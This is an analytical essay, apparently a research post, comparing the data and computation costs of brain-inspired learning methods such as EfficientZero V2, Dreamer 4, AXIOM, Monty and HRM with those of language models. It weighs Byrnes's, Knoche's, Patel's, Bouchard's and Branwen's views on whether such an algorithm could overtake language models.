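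A better planning method can still use less computation than a worse one. In Quadruped Walk, a harder task with a four-legged body, replacing the program's search with an older method lowered the score from 926 to 255, even though the older method used 50 simulated steps per decision instead of 32. This is an improvement in both data and computation over another program that plans, but not over a standard method that doesn't plan.

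### More updates per real step

Replay on its own is easier to measure, because a researcher can change how often a program trains on stored experience without changing anything else. Rybkin, Nauman and colleagues (2025), in *Value-Based Deep RL Scales Predictably*, varied the number of updates per real step in programs that learn to estimate the future reward from each action but don't plan. These programs aren't especially brain-like, but the results show how much data replay can save and how much computation it takes.

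For four simulated robots, including a running cheetah and a humanoid, the data needed to reach a fixed score followed

$$D(\sigma) = D_{\min}\left[1 + \left(\frac{\sigma}{4.02}\right)^{-0.69}\right],$$

where $\sigma$ is the number of updates per real step. $D_{\min}$ is the amount of data that the program would need even with unlimited updates. The best batch size, the number of stored moments used in each update, shrank as $\sigma^{-0.33}$. Computation per real step therefore grew as $\sigma^{0.67}$, more slowly than the number of updates.

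The fitted formulas give these factors relative to one update per step:

| Updates per real step | Data saving ($s$) | Computation per real step ($k$) | Total computation ($k/s$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 1.8 | 2.5 | 1.4 |
| 8 | 2.2 | 4.0 | 1.8 |
| 16 | 2.6 | 6.4 | 2.5 |

The pattern resembles training a language model on the same text several times. The first extra updates save a lot of data for little additional computation, but later ones save less data and require more computation. Even infinitely many updates per step would reduce the data needed by only a factor of 3.6 compared with one update per step. On a second set of tasks, with a larger and more modern network, the limit was about 1.6. On those tasks, eight updates per step reduced the data needed by a factor of 1.4 and roughly doubled the total computation.

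Extra updates can also make the results worse, because the program overfits its stored experience and its network gradually loses the ability to learn from new targets (plasticity loss). Rybkin and colleagues counteracted these problems with smaller batches and a lower learning rate. Someone who raised the number of updates without changing these settings would underestimate what replay can do, just as the usual weight decay makes ordinary language models look worse on repeated text.

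The best number of updates per real step also depends on how hard data is to collect. When Rybkin and colleagues measured data by the time it took to collect, the best number fell as the overall budget grew, so a developer with a larger budget should put a larger share of it into new experience. One of their simulators runs so many copies of a robot at once that collecting data takes almost no time per step, and there they tested ratios from one update per 1,024 real steps down to one per 65,536.

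Extra updates also lengthen training and are hard to speed up with more hardware because, as *Compute-Optimal Scaling for Value-Based Deep RL* (2025) explains, they have to happen one after another. A developer could instead use the extra computation for a larger network, which needs more memory but allows more work in parallel. All of these results come from small networks. Those for the four simulated robots had about 150,000 parameters, and the larger ones about 5 million, so the exact factors may not apply to a model with billions.

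### Imagined practice in Dreamer

The Dreamer programs practice in a learned model, playing through long simulated stretches of a game and learning from the rewards the model predicts. EfficientZero V2 instead looks a few steps ahead before it acts. The best-known test of the Dreamer programs is obtaining a diamond in Minecraft, where each new game takes place in a different, randomly generated world. An experienced person needs about 20 minutes and 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions to get one.

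In *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), the third version of the Dreamer program learned to find diamonds in Minecraft without human examples. Every trained copy found diamonds within 100 million steps, or about 1,400 hours of play. Larger models scored higher across the tests and needed less data. The Minecraft task was somewhat simplified, since the program could craft an item with a single command instead of moving objects around on the screen.

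*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) gave the next version, Dreamer 4, the full controls but no access to the game during training. Dreamer 4 learned only from 2,541 hours of recordings of people playing, with their mouse movements and key presses.

Dreamer 4 first learned to predict the next video frame from the previous frames and the player's actions. It then learned to imitate the players and to predict when they would complete a task such as making a pickaxe. Finally, it predicted what would happen if it played on from recorded moments, and adjusted its choices towards those that led to higher predicted reward.

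In 1,000 hour-long test games, it made a stone pickaxe over 90 percent of the time and an iron one 29 percent of the time. It found diamonds in 0.7 percent of games. No earlier program had found diamonds without practising in the game, but a skilled person would find them far more reliably.

Hafner and colleagues emphasise that Dreamer 4 did much better than OpenAI's earlier program VPT with about a hundredth of the data. VPT had learned from 270,000 hours of YouTube videos, with another program guessing which keys the players had pressed. However, a program that merely imitated Dreamer 4's 2,541 hours of recordings also beat VPT, so some of the saving came from cleaner data and more modern training rather than from imagined practice.

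Comparing Dreamer 4 before and after the last stage is a better test of imagined practice, since both versions use the same recordings. Imagined practice made the program succeed more often and reach each item sooner, with larger gains on the harder items. Imitation also worked better when it started from the video model than from Gemma 3, a general model of images and text trained on far more data. This suggests that learning to predict the game was useful even before any imagined practice.

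Imagined practice takes a lot of computation. For each frame of 256 main tokens, Dreamer 4 makes four passes through its prediction network, which has 1.6 billion parameters. A frame therefore takes roughly $3 \times 10^{12}$ FLOPs, and a second of play takes about $7 \times 10^{13}$, not far below the lower estimate of $10^{14}$ for running a whole human brain for a second. An hour of imagined play takes about an hour on a single H100, a powerful AI chip.

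The total computation for training is harder to work out. Hafner and colleagues used between 256 and 1,024 of Google's TPU v5p chips, but calculating the number of operations also requires the length of the run. They also don't compare Dreamer 4's total with VPT's. The hundredfold saving in data therefore can't be turned into a value of $k/s$.

The final design of the video model needs much less computation for imagination than a plain version, producing 21 frames a second instead of 0.8, at much better quality. Much of the speed came from training the network to take larger steps when it turns noise into a picture, so that it needs four passes per frame instead of 64. This improvement was ordinary engineering and didn't involve any new idea about the brain.

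Dreamer 4 also reduces the need for recorded actions without much extra computation. Hafner and colleagues trained the model on all 2,541 hours of video but gave it the players' actions for only 100 of them. By one measure of how closely its predicted frames matched the real ones, the model still got 85 percent of the benefit of having every action, and by another it got the full benefit. For robots, video is plentiful and records of motor commands are scarce, so a 25-fold saving in hours of recorded actions could be more valuable than a saving in video.

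Self-driving cars provide a larger test. According to Byrnes's critic, Waymo trains its driving program on billions of miles in a learned simulator, and Tesla trains its program in a model built from its cars' videos. Waymo's cars have also driven about 200 million real miles without a driver, and Tesla's customers have driven 10 billion with its software. These distances don't show how much data the methods need, because the companies would have collected many of those miles anyway by operating their cars. But no one has yet published an example of a car that used imagined practice to learn to drive from anything like a teenager's experience.

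### Learning rules for the brain

Other researchers base learning methods on how the brain might change its connections. Language models learn by backpropagation, the backward pass that follows each prediction in training. The brain has no obvious way to do this, since it would need feedback connections that mirror the forward ones and a separate backward phase. Neuroscientists have therefore looked for rules that each synapse could follow using only nearby signals.

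Predictive coding is a well-known family of such rules. Each layer of a network predicts the activity of the next, and the whole network adjusts its activity to minimize the prediction errors before any connections change. In a 2024 paper in Nature Neuroscience, Song and colleagues called this principle prospective configuration, because the neurons first settle into the pattern of activity they should have after learning.

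Song and colleagues give the example of a bear that sees a river and expects to hear water and smell fish. One day its ear is injured and it hears nothing. Backpropagation weakens connections that the two expectations share, so the bear also becomes less sure of smelling fish. With prospective configuration, the network's activity first settles into a pattern that fits the missing sound and the remaining smell. Its connections change only afterwards, and some of them adjust to protect the expectation of smell. Reducing this interference should help a learner that sees each example only once or has to learn several tasks in turn. Song and colleagues found such advantages in small networks, including some that learned to classify simple images.

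Settling adds computation because a computer has to simulate it as a series of passes through the network for every example. If settling took 50 passes, $k$ would be about 50, and the rule would save computation only if it needed less than a fiftieth of the data. A physical circuit might settle by itself almost instantly, as the brain presumably does, but that would be an advantage of the hardware.

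Byrnes's critic makes a similar point about learning rules for the brain in general. Many of them run the network repeatedly before each update or require helper networks, and none has matched backpropagation on the largest machine-learning tasks. He argues that we should expect this because the rules evolved for slow, noisy cells that can't coordinate over long distances, and graphics chips don't have those limitations. That is a good reason to doubt that the learning rule explains the brain's data advantage, although poor results on today's chips don't prove that a better version is impossible.

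### Built-in assumptions about objects

Convolutional networks save both data and computation by building in a true assumption about images. *AXIOM* (2025) describes a program from the AI company VERSES that applies the same idea to video games. The program starts with assumptions similar to those babies seem to have, that objects move smoothly and affect each other mainly by contact.

AXIOM treats each image as a collection of blobs, each with a position, colour and shape. It sorts the blobs into types and builds up a shared list of simple motions such as falling, sliding and bouncing. Another part of the program learns when an object switches from one motion to another, for example when it gets close to a wall. AXIOM adds a new type or motion when the existing ones don't fit the data, and later merges any that prove unnecessary.

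AXIOM learns from one frame at a time. It doesn't replay old frames or calculate the gradients that backpropagation produces, so it avoids two of the main sources of computation in EfficientZero V2. It learned ten games within 10,000 steps each, a tenth of what Atari 100k allows. *AXIOM* reports that it outperformed leading deep-learning programs at that point, with far fewer parameters.

However, VERSES's researchers also designed the ten games. Each has plain single-coloured shapes that move along continuous paths and only occasionally interact, which matches the assumptions built into AXIOM. They chose simple pictures to study how the program learns motion without the separate problem of recognising complicated objects. That is a sensible experiment, but it gives the program an advantage it wouldn't have in a game with detailed scenery. The researchers acknowledge they haven't tried AXIOM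 on the complicated control tasks that other researchers use.

Avoiding gradients doesn't by itself show that AXIOM uses less computation overall, because it still has to update its probabilities and evaluate possible actions. It could plausibly save both data and computation on these games, and independent researchers could test this on Atari 100k. AXIOM isn't the only program of its kind to learn quickly. In 2021 Tsividis and colleagues found that a program with built-in ideas about objects, physics, agents and goals could learn simple Atari-style games from about as little play as people need.

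Monty, from the Thousand Brains Project, similarly relies on assumptions about the structure of physical objects. The project grew out of the company Numenta, whose founder Jeff Hawkins believes that the cortex consists of thousands of similar columns that each learn complete models of objects. Monty moves a small sensor over an object and records which features it finds at which positions. To recognise the object later, it checks which stored models fit the features and movements, and several modules can vote on the answer.

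Monty learns mostly by adding new points to a model, so it needs few views of an object, and learning a new object doesn't overwrite an old one. In 2025 the project's own researchers tested it on 77 household objects in a simulator and reported that it learned from less data and with less computation than a vision transformer, a standard image-recognition network. As with AXIOM, the task suits the program, because Monty always has the position of its sensor and has to identify solid objects with fixed shapes. Nobody has shown how the same approach would learn grammar or contract law, which have no surface to explore.

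### The Hierarchical Reasoning Model

In June 2025 the company Sapient Intelligence announced the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, which appeared to save both data and computation on abstract reasoning. It has two connected modules, one slow and one fast, modelled on brain regions that work at different speeds. With 27 million parameters and about 1,000 training examples, it scored around 40 percent on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles that require inferring a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. Some much larger language models scored lower at the time.

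ARC Prize, which runs the test, examined the model that August. The model scored 32 percent on hidden puzzles, still a strong result for its size. But when ARC Prize replaced the two modules with an ordinary transformer of similar size, the score fell by only a few points. Most of the gain came from a loop that feeds the model's answer back in so that the model can improve it, and from training on many altered copies of each puzzle, with the colours swapped or the grid rotated. The training set also included the example pairs from the puzzles later used to test the model, and the model learned relatively little from other puzzles.

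The figure of 1,000 examples leaves out a lot of computation per sample, because each puzzle becomes hundreds of training examples and the model works on each of them several times. The method may still take less total computation than a large language model, since the network is tiny, but it can solve only the kinds of puzzle it trained on. ARC Prize's comparison with an ordinary transformer showed that the brain-inspired part of the design contributed little.

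### Learning language from a child's number of words

The BabyLM Challenge tests data efficiency on language, a much broader task than any of these games. Its organizers give researchers either 10 million or 100 million words of English, much of it transcribed speech and text for children, and score the models they train on grammar and language understanding. The larger amount is the usual, rather generous estimate of how many words a child has heard by age 12 or 13.

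In the first round, in 2023, many teams ordered the text from simple to difficult to imitate how children learn. The organizers concluded that this mostly didn't help. GPT-BERT won the second round, in 2024. It is a transformer by Charpentier and Samuel that combines next-word prediction with filling in missing words, a mixture they later tested on repeated data. In a separate track, teams could train on images as well as text, since children learn from both, but no entry beat the organizers' baselines.

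The organizers also found in 2024 that models trained with more FLOPs tended to score higher. The challenge had limited the number of words but not the number of times a model could train on them, so teams could make up for scarce data with computation. For the 2025 round, the organizers limited training to ten passes over the text, partly to make the contest fairer to teams with fewer chips and partly because a child can't hear each conversation hundreds of times.

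BabyLM shows that a model can learn a good deal of English grammar from as many words as a child hears. It hasn't produced a brain-like method that does so with less computation than a well-tuned transformer, and the best models still lack most of what a 12-year-old knows.

### Savings in both on broad tasks

The best evidence for saving both data and computation on language comes from a method only loosely connected to the brain. Byrnes's critic describes 2026 work by Lee and colleagues, who trained a transformer on moving patterns before giving it any text. A simple random rule generated each pattern, and the model had to infer the rule to predict what came next. This is a little like giving a newborn useful learning habits before it has any experience.

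Training first on about 160 million tokens of these patterns made later training on text, mathematics or code 1.4 to 1.6 times faster and lowered perplexity by up to 6 percent. The patterns worked better than ten times as many tokens of ordinary web text used in the same preliminary stage. If the later training needs proportionally less text, $s$ is about 1.5 and $k$ is close to 1, so total computation falls by about a third. That would save both data and computation, but a factor of 1.5 is tiny compared with the factor of tens of thousands suggested by children's word counts.

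None of the brain-inspired methods has published results showing that it saves both data and computation on a task as broad as general language. EfficientZero V2 and Dreamer 4 work on more varied tasks than AXIOM or Monty, but they use a lot of computation per real sample, and their papers don't give the totals needed to calculate $k/s$.

| Method | Real data | Computation | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
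| EfficientZero V2 | Two hours per Atari game | No total for Atari, 18 percent less training time than TD-MPC2 on one control task | 26 Atari games and 40 control tasks |
| Eight updates per real step instead of one | 2.2 times less | 1.8 times more in total | Four simulated robots |
| Dreamer 4 | 2,541 hours, about a hundredth of VPT's | Number of chips but no total | Minecraft |
| Prospective configuration | Less in some small tests | Many passes to settle before each update | Small networks, including image classifiers |
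| AXIOM | 10,000 steps per game | Lower according to its developers | Ten games made to test it |
| Monty | A few views per object | Lower according to its developers | 77 household objects |
| Hierarchical Reasoning Model | About 1,000 examples | Small network, but many altered copies and repeated attempts | Puzzles |
| BabyLM entries | 10 or 100 million words | More computation went with higher scores in 2024 | English grammar and understanding |
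| Training on patterns before text | About 1.5 times less | About a third less in total, if the speed-up reflects fewer tokens | Text, mathematics and code |

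## What follows for whether a brain-like algorithm could overtake language models?

The argument that a brain-like algorithm would overtake language models usually has three premises:

1. People learn from far less data than language models do.
2. A learning algorithm running on ordinary chips could do the same.
3. A shortage of data limits language models.

The conclusion doesn't follow from these premises, because none of them is about computation. An algorithm with $k$ below $s$ would overtake language models whether or not data was scarce. One with $k$ above $s$ would do so only if data was scarce and the budget was past the break-even point.

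The premise about chips also combines the claims that such an algorithm is possible and that somebody will find it soon enough to matter. Five writers on the data gap accept different parts of the argument. Three of them, Byrnes, Patel and Byrnes's critic Samuel Knoche, appeared in earlier sections. Knoche's essay is *Dissolving the Deep Learning Sample Efficiency Gap* (June 2026). Yarrow Bouchard, who writes on the Effective Altruism Forum, set out her view in *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* (2025). The essayist Gwern Branwen proposed an explanation of the gap in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* (2024).

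| | People need much less data | Chips could do the same | Data limits language models | Total computation needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Byrnes | Yes | Yes | Hardly matters | Far less than language models |
| Knoche | Mostly an unfair comparison | Yes, largely with known methods | Partly | More |
| Patel | Yes, by at least thousands of times | Leaves open | For unfamiliar work, not for common tasks | Gives no estimate |
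| Bouchard | Yes | Some day, but nobody knows how | Yes | Unknown, perhaps very large |
| Branwen | Yes | Perhaps, with huge networks | Takes no position | Probably less |

### Byrnes's forecast of one gaming GPU

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system that can learn and do the full range of intellectual work that people can. In 2025 Byrnes guessed that one consumer gaming graphics chip (GPU) would be enough to train AGI from scratch and run it at human speed. He guessed that training would take a thousandth of the computation developers were using to train language models in 2022.

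A thousandth of Chinchilla's training computation is $6 \times 10^{20}$ FLOP, which an RTX 4090 could perform in about three months. Byrnes's figure for the brain, $10^{14}$ FLOPs per second, comes to 100 times as much over 20 years and would take the same chip about 24 years. He expects shortcuts that leave out irrelevant biology to reduce the computation by about the same factor, but nobody has found those shortcuts yet.

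His broader point still holds without them, since two dozen such chips could do the same work in a year. At the illustrative price of $10^{18}$ operations per dollar, that work would cost $60,000. If the estimate of the brain's operation count is even close to right, many university laboratories can already afford the computation and lack only the algorithm.

Byrnes told Knoche that sample efficiency isn't the main reason for his forecast, which rests mostly on his estimate of the brain's computation. Showing that children receive more data than the word counts suggest would therefore do little to weaken the forecast.

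Byrnes's evidence that such an algorithm exists is the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer. It has about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers of cells. He thinks they all run more or less the same learning algorithm, starting from random connections. Human brains have changed little since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees, yet people have since used them to invent farming, computers and rockets.

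Byrnes thinks data scarcity hardly matters because language models are the wrong kind of algorithm. They get most of their power from imitating human text, which he expects to limit them to roughly what people already know. He doesn't think any amount of data or computation would let them found a company and grow it to a billion dollars a year in revenue without human help.

One objection is that somebody would already have found an algorithm this valuable. Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs of this kind are rare, but compares the search to that for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved mathematics problem with a million-dollar prize. The proof might turn out to be fairly simple once somebody finds it. Neuroscientists have dozens of conflicting theories of the cortex, and the simulations based on them have no practical use. Byrnes takes this as a sign that important ideas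 are still missing, but it is also decent evidence that they are hard to find.

### Knoche's case for more computation

Knoche thinks unfair comparisons account for most of the gap. He expects developers to close much of the rest with learned world models, replay, generated text, built-in rewards and larger networks, most of which take extra computation. Some methods, such as training on simple patterns before text, save both data and computation. But he thinks developers will use up these easy gains, after which saving more data will require more computation.

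Knoche concludes that training AGI would probably take at least a thousand times what the best consumer GPU can provide. A thousand RTX 4090s running for a year could perform $2.5 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, which is only about four times Chinchilla's total and a two-hundredth of the estimate for Grok 4. A brain-like algorithm could therefore need a thousand times more computation than Byrnes expects and still use far less than the largest language models do. Knoche also makes the much stronger claim that closing the gap would probably take more computation than the largest current models use. Matching the estimate for Grok 4's training computation would take about 200,000 RTX 4090s running for a year.

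Knoche's evidence comes from existing methods, so it is a good guide to how much compute it takes to save data today but a weak guide to an undiscovered algorithm. Byrnes's evidence has the opposite problem, because nobody can learn how to reproduce what the brain does from a count of its operations.

The two also disagree less about running a trained system than about training one. Knoche accepts that AGI might eventually run on a gaming GPU, since developers can train a small model for a long time so that it takes little compute to use. He doubts that it could teach itself much more on the same chip, because replay, planning and updates to its world model would still need a lot of computation.

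The size of the training run matters for policy because some proposals for controlling AI rely on governments monitoring large collections of chips. Knoche thinks this monitoring will remain useful, but it would miss a system trained on a gaming computer.

### The argument about self-driving cars

In the comments on Knoche's essay, Byrnes claimed that no existing algorithm could learn to drive in 30 hours, even after 18 years of general experience. He expected two answers, that the resulting model would be too big for a car's computer or that training it would take too much computation, and said he disagreed with both.

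In reply, Knoche said he thinks there is about a 60 percent chance that a much larger version of EfficientZero V2 could learn to drive as well as a person from around two years of varied driving on real roads. That version would need over a thousand times the memory of Tesla's current onboard computer. He agrees that some algorithmic ideas are missing, especially for learning a world model that transfers to new tasks. But he expects those ideas to need more computation, and grants that he may be failing to imagine the alternatives.

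Even if this worked, it wouldn't meet Byrnes's challenge. Two years of continuous driving is about 17,500 hours, nearly 600 times a learner's 30 hours. At 30 miles an hour, that is about 525,000 miles, or 1/400 of the distance Waymo's cars have driven without a driver. It would improve greatly on current practice, but it wouldn't show that a program can use general experience the way a teenager does.

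Byrnes concedes that there is another coherent explanation, in which the brain is like a language model with 100 trillion parameters and its size explains both why it needs less data and why AGI hasn't arrived. He rejects this because brains keep learning, plan with a model of the world and don't learn by imitation as language models do. The circuits of the cortex also look nothing like the layers of a transformer. These differences are real, but he doesn't show how much data each one saves. The scaling laws give a more direct reason to doubt the explanation, since they imply that enlarging today's models can reduce the data they need only about tenfold.

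### When data-hungry training pays

Patel thinks people are on a different scaling curve from language models, but in *The data black hole at the center of AI* he argues that data-hungry training can still be very profitable. It would never be worth training a person who had to read every public code repository before becoming a competent programmer, but a model can read them all in parallel, and its developer can spread the cost over billions of sessions.

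Suppose teaching a model to handle one type of insurance claim costs $50 million, including expert demonstrations and computation, and running it costs $1 per claim. Teaching a person costs $20,000, and their time costs $20 per claim. Each person can handle 20,000 claims over a career.

| Number of claims | Model's cost per claim | Human cost per claim |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | $5,001 | $22 |
| 2.5 million | $21 | $21 |
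| 1 billion | $1.05 | $21 |

Teaching the model costs 2,500 times as much as teaching a person. This hardly matters when there are a billion claims, but it makes the model a very poor investment when there are only 10,000.

Changing conditions can make a common task resemble a rare one. If new rules forced the developer to retrain the model from scratch every month, it would need 2.5 million claims a month to break even. The model might keep most of what it had learned, so each update would need less training, but a person could perhaps learn the new rules from a short memo.

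Learning on the job creates a similar problem. If 1,000 insurers each have 10,000 claims and their own procedures, there are 10 million claims in total, four times the break-even number. But teaching a separate model for each insurer at the original price would still cost $5,001 per claim. A general model could instead read each insurer's written procedures in its prompt, which might be enough for many claims, but it would lack what employees know and have never written down.

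A method that cut the teaching cost a thousandfold, to $50,000, would lower the model's cost per claim from $5,001 to $6 for the 10,000 rare claims. For the billion common claims, it would save only five cents per claim. If the new method also cost $5 per claim to run instead of $1, it would still be cheaper for the rare claims but more expensive for the common ones. A data-saving algorithm could therefore take over specialised and fast-changing work while language models were still used for the most common tasks.

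Knoche similarly argues that even if models always needed 100 times as much data as people, this wouldn't prevent rapid automation of jobs, because each extra copy of a trained model needs only the computation to run it. People would keep an advantage where teaching and running a model cost more than their wages and the work changed faster than developers could retrain the model.

The share of work like this is uncertain. Patel thinks software engineers regularly face problems far from anything in the training data, and would bet that demand for them will be higher in 2028 than in 2026. He says the leading developers plan to automate AI research first and then have the automated researchers solve sample efficiency. Language models might then help invent the algorithm that overtakes them. Byrnes expects them to help as programming libraries and search engines do, but doubts they will make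 the discovery themselves.

### Bouchard and the time to AGI

Bouchard treats data efficiency as one of six research problems that stand between current AI and AGI. The others are planning at several levels of detail, continual learning, learning from video, generalization and reliability. She thinks language models have made no progress on any of them. She concludes that AGI is very unlikely within five to ten years and that nobody can say whether it is 30 or 120 years away.

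One of her examples is AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II. It first learned to imitate people by training on 971,000 recorded games, about 18.5 years of continuous play. Bouchard says it then played against itself for the equivalent of 60,000 years, while Knoche calculates about 13,300 from the published details of its training. Either figure far exceeds a human lifetime, although AlphaStar started without a person's general knowledge of objects, maps and opponents.

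The claim that there has been no progress is too strong when applied to data efficiency. A trained language model can often learn a new notation from one example in its prompt. Knoche also cites two years of rising scores on the ARC-AGI puzzles, each of which provides only a few examples. But a model usually loses what it learns this way when the session ends, so much of the problem of continual learning remains unsolved.

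In a comment, Bouchard puts the chance of AGI in the next decade at much less than 0.01 percent, largely because of these six problems. That is hard to reconcile with her view that nobody can predict progress in basic science. If the problems were independent and each had a 50 percent chance of being solved within a decade, the chance of solving all six would be about 1.6 percent. For that chance to fall below 0.01 percent, each problem's chance would have to be below about 22 percent. The problems may not be independent, because a single new learning algorithm could solve several of them, as Byrnes expects.

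Byrnes has also challenged Bouchard on how fast a new approach can develop. In 2018 language models were an obscure research topic, and seven years later they could solve problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. Bouchard replied that they still weren't AGI by then, and that a lot of progress isn't necessarily enough. Both points seem right, but Byrnes's example makes it hard to be nearly certain about what an unknown method could achieve in a decade.

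They also start from different figures for computation. Bouchard cites a common estimate that the brain performs about $10^{18}$ FLOPs per second, comparable to one of the world's fastest supercomputers. If AGI needed that much, few researchers could afford to test new ideas. Byrnes's figure is $10^{14}$. Carlsmith thinks $10^{15}$ is more likely than not enough, which is much closer to Byrnes's figure than to Bouchard's.

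Knoche originally described Byrnes and Bouchard as drawing nearly opposite conclusions from the same gap. Byrnes objected that the two views were compatible, since both hold that current algorithms lack something fundamental. The size of the gap doesn't indicate how long it will take to find what is missing.

### Branwen's unexplained anomaly

Branwen doesn't think any of the usual explanations for the gap works. Like Byrnes, he doubts that the quantity of sensory data matters much. Training on images as well as text hasn't much changed how performance improves with data. Robotics data hasn't helped models with other tasks either, whereas models trained on text have helped robots.

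Branwen also doubts that children learn quickly because they choose their own data. Children often watch the same video hundreds of times. As a child, Branwen spent weeks of his first Mario game jumping into the first pit because he found the sound effect funny, and he presumably learned very little from the thousandth repetition. He and Knoche both doubt that the brain's learning rule is much better than backpropagation.

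Artificial networks seem about as data-efficient as people or animals in some narrow comparisons. Researchers have compared the vision of transformers with that of newborn chicks raised in virtual reality, and have tested whether language models can learn to translate an unfamiliar language from one grammar book. An explanation of the gap in data efficiency should also account for these cases.

Branwen proposes that brains are enormous networks trained on small, varied datasets with very large adjustments at each step. These adjustments would keep pushing the network out of solutions that only memorise the data, until it reached one that generalised well. The network would perform poorly until late in training and remember few details, which Branwen thinks is also true of people. He expects this approach to save both data and computation, but rates the idea as "unlikely".

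Training a brain-like algorithm wouldn't have to take an enormous amount of compute. A network with 100 trillion parameters takes about $6 \times 10^{14}$ FLOPs per training token. A single pass over a child's 200 million words would take $1.6 \times 10^{23}$ FLOPs, about a quarter of the compute used to train Chinchilla. Even 100 passes would take 3 percent of Grok 4's estimated training compute.

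But under the Chinchilla law, even an infinitely large network would have a loss of about 3.5 after a single pass over that much text, compared with 1.97 for Chinchilla. The proposal works only if the large adjustments put the network on a different scaling curve. Branwen suggests testing this by training models with several trillion parameters for relatively few steps, then giving them arithmetic problems and images altered to fool them.

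### Observations that would separate the positions

| Positions | Observation on which they differ |
|---|---|
| Byrnes and Knoche | How much total computation a program needs to learn many kinds of task from about as much experience as a person has |
| Byrnes and Patel | Whether language models help with the search for a better algorithm or carry it out themselves |
| Byrnes and Bouchard | Whether a small team with modest computing power can turn a new method into broad competence within a few years |
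| Byrnes and Branwen | Whether an ordinary network can learn like a person if it is much larger and trained differently |
| Knoche and Patel | Whether a model with an adult's background knowledge still needs far more examples of a new skill than an adult does |
| Knoche and Bouchard | Whether combining world models, replay and continual learning closes most of the gap without a major new idea |
| Knoche and Branwen | Whether training on video and sound greatly reduces the text a model needs |
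| Patel and Bouchard | How much valuable work developers can prepare a model for in advance |
| Patel and Branwen | Whether changing the training method lets a larger network save much more than ten times the data |
| Bouchard and Branwen | Whether changing how networks train also makes them generalise reliably |

### Companies betting on data efficiency

Investors are now funding research into some of these questions. Harvard Statistics' *Asher Spector Featured in the Wall Street Journal* (2026) describes Flapping Airplanes, a start-up that aims to build models that learn without massive datasets. The start-up raised $180 million in early 2026. According to The Decoder's *Two startups want to replace how AI learns*, the company estimates that people are 100,000 to a million times more data-efficient than current models. The company is considering new loss functions and possibly a replacement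 for gradient descent.

The founders don't promise to save computation. TBPN Digest's *Flapping Airplanes raises $180M at $1.5B valuation to train human-level AI* (2026) summarises an interview in which they said they would spend most of the money on computing. One of them, Aidan Smith, suspects that data-efficient models could be larger than today's and might not be cheaper to run, because he thinks the brain uses more computation per token than current models do. In other words, he expects a large $s$ and a $k$ above 1.

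Smith also said that a million-fold improvement in data efficiency would make it a million times easier to adapt AI to a particular industry. The industry would have to supply a million times less data, but the computation would not necessarily fall by as much. With the earlier estimates for the brain, an $s$ of 75,000 reduces total computation by a factor of only 200 to 2,000. The founders see demand in robotics, scientific discovery and trading, where customers often have too little data for current methods. They had chosen not to take on customers yet, to concentrate on research.

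Sequoia's *Partnering With Flapping Airplanes* calls data efficiency the problem likely to define the next wave of AI, but Sequoia is an investor in Flapping Airplanes. The Decoder reports that Core Automation, founded by former OpenAI researcher Jerry Tworek, wants to develop designs that need much less training data and was seeking up to $1 billion.

Netholabs, whose stated aim is "general intelligence at biological efficiency", plans to record detailed brain activity and behaviour in living animals and train large models on the recordings. A model could learn to predict an animal's brain activity and still learn from experience less efficiently than the animal does. To show that the approach saves data, Netholabs would have to give its model a new task and count how many examples it needed.
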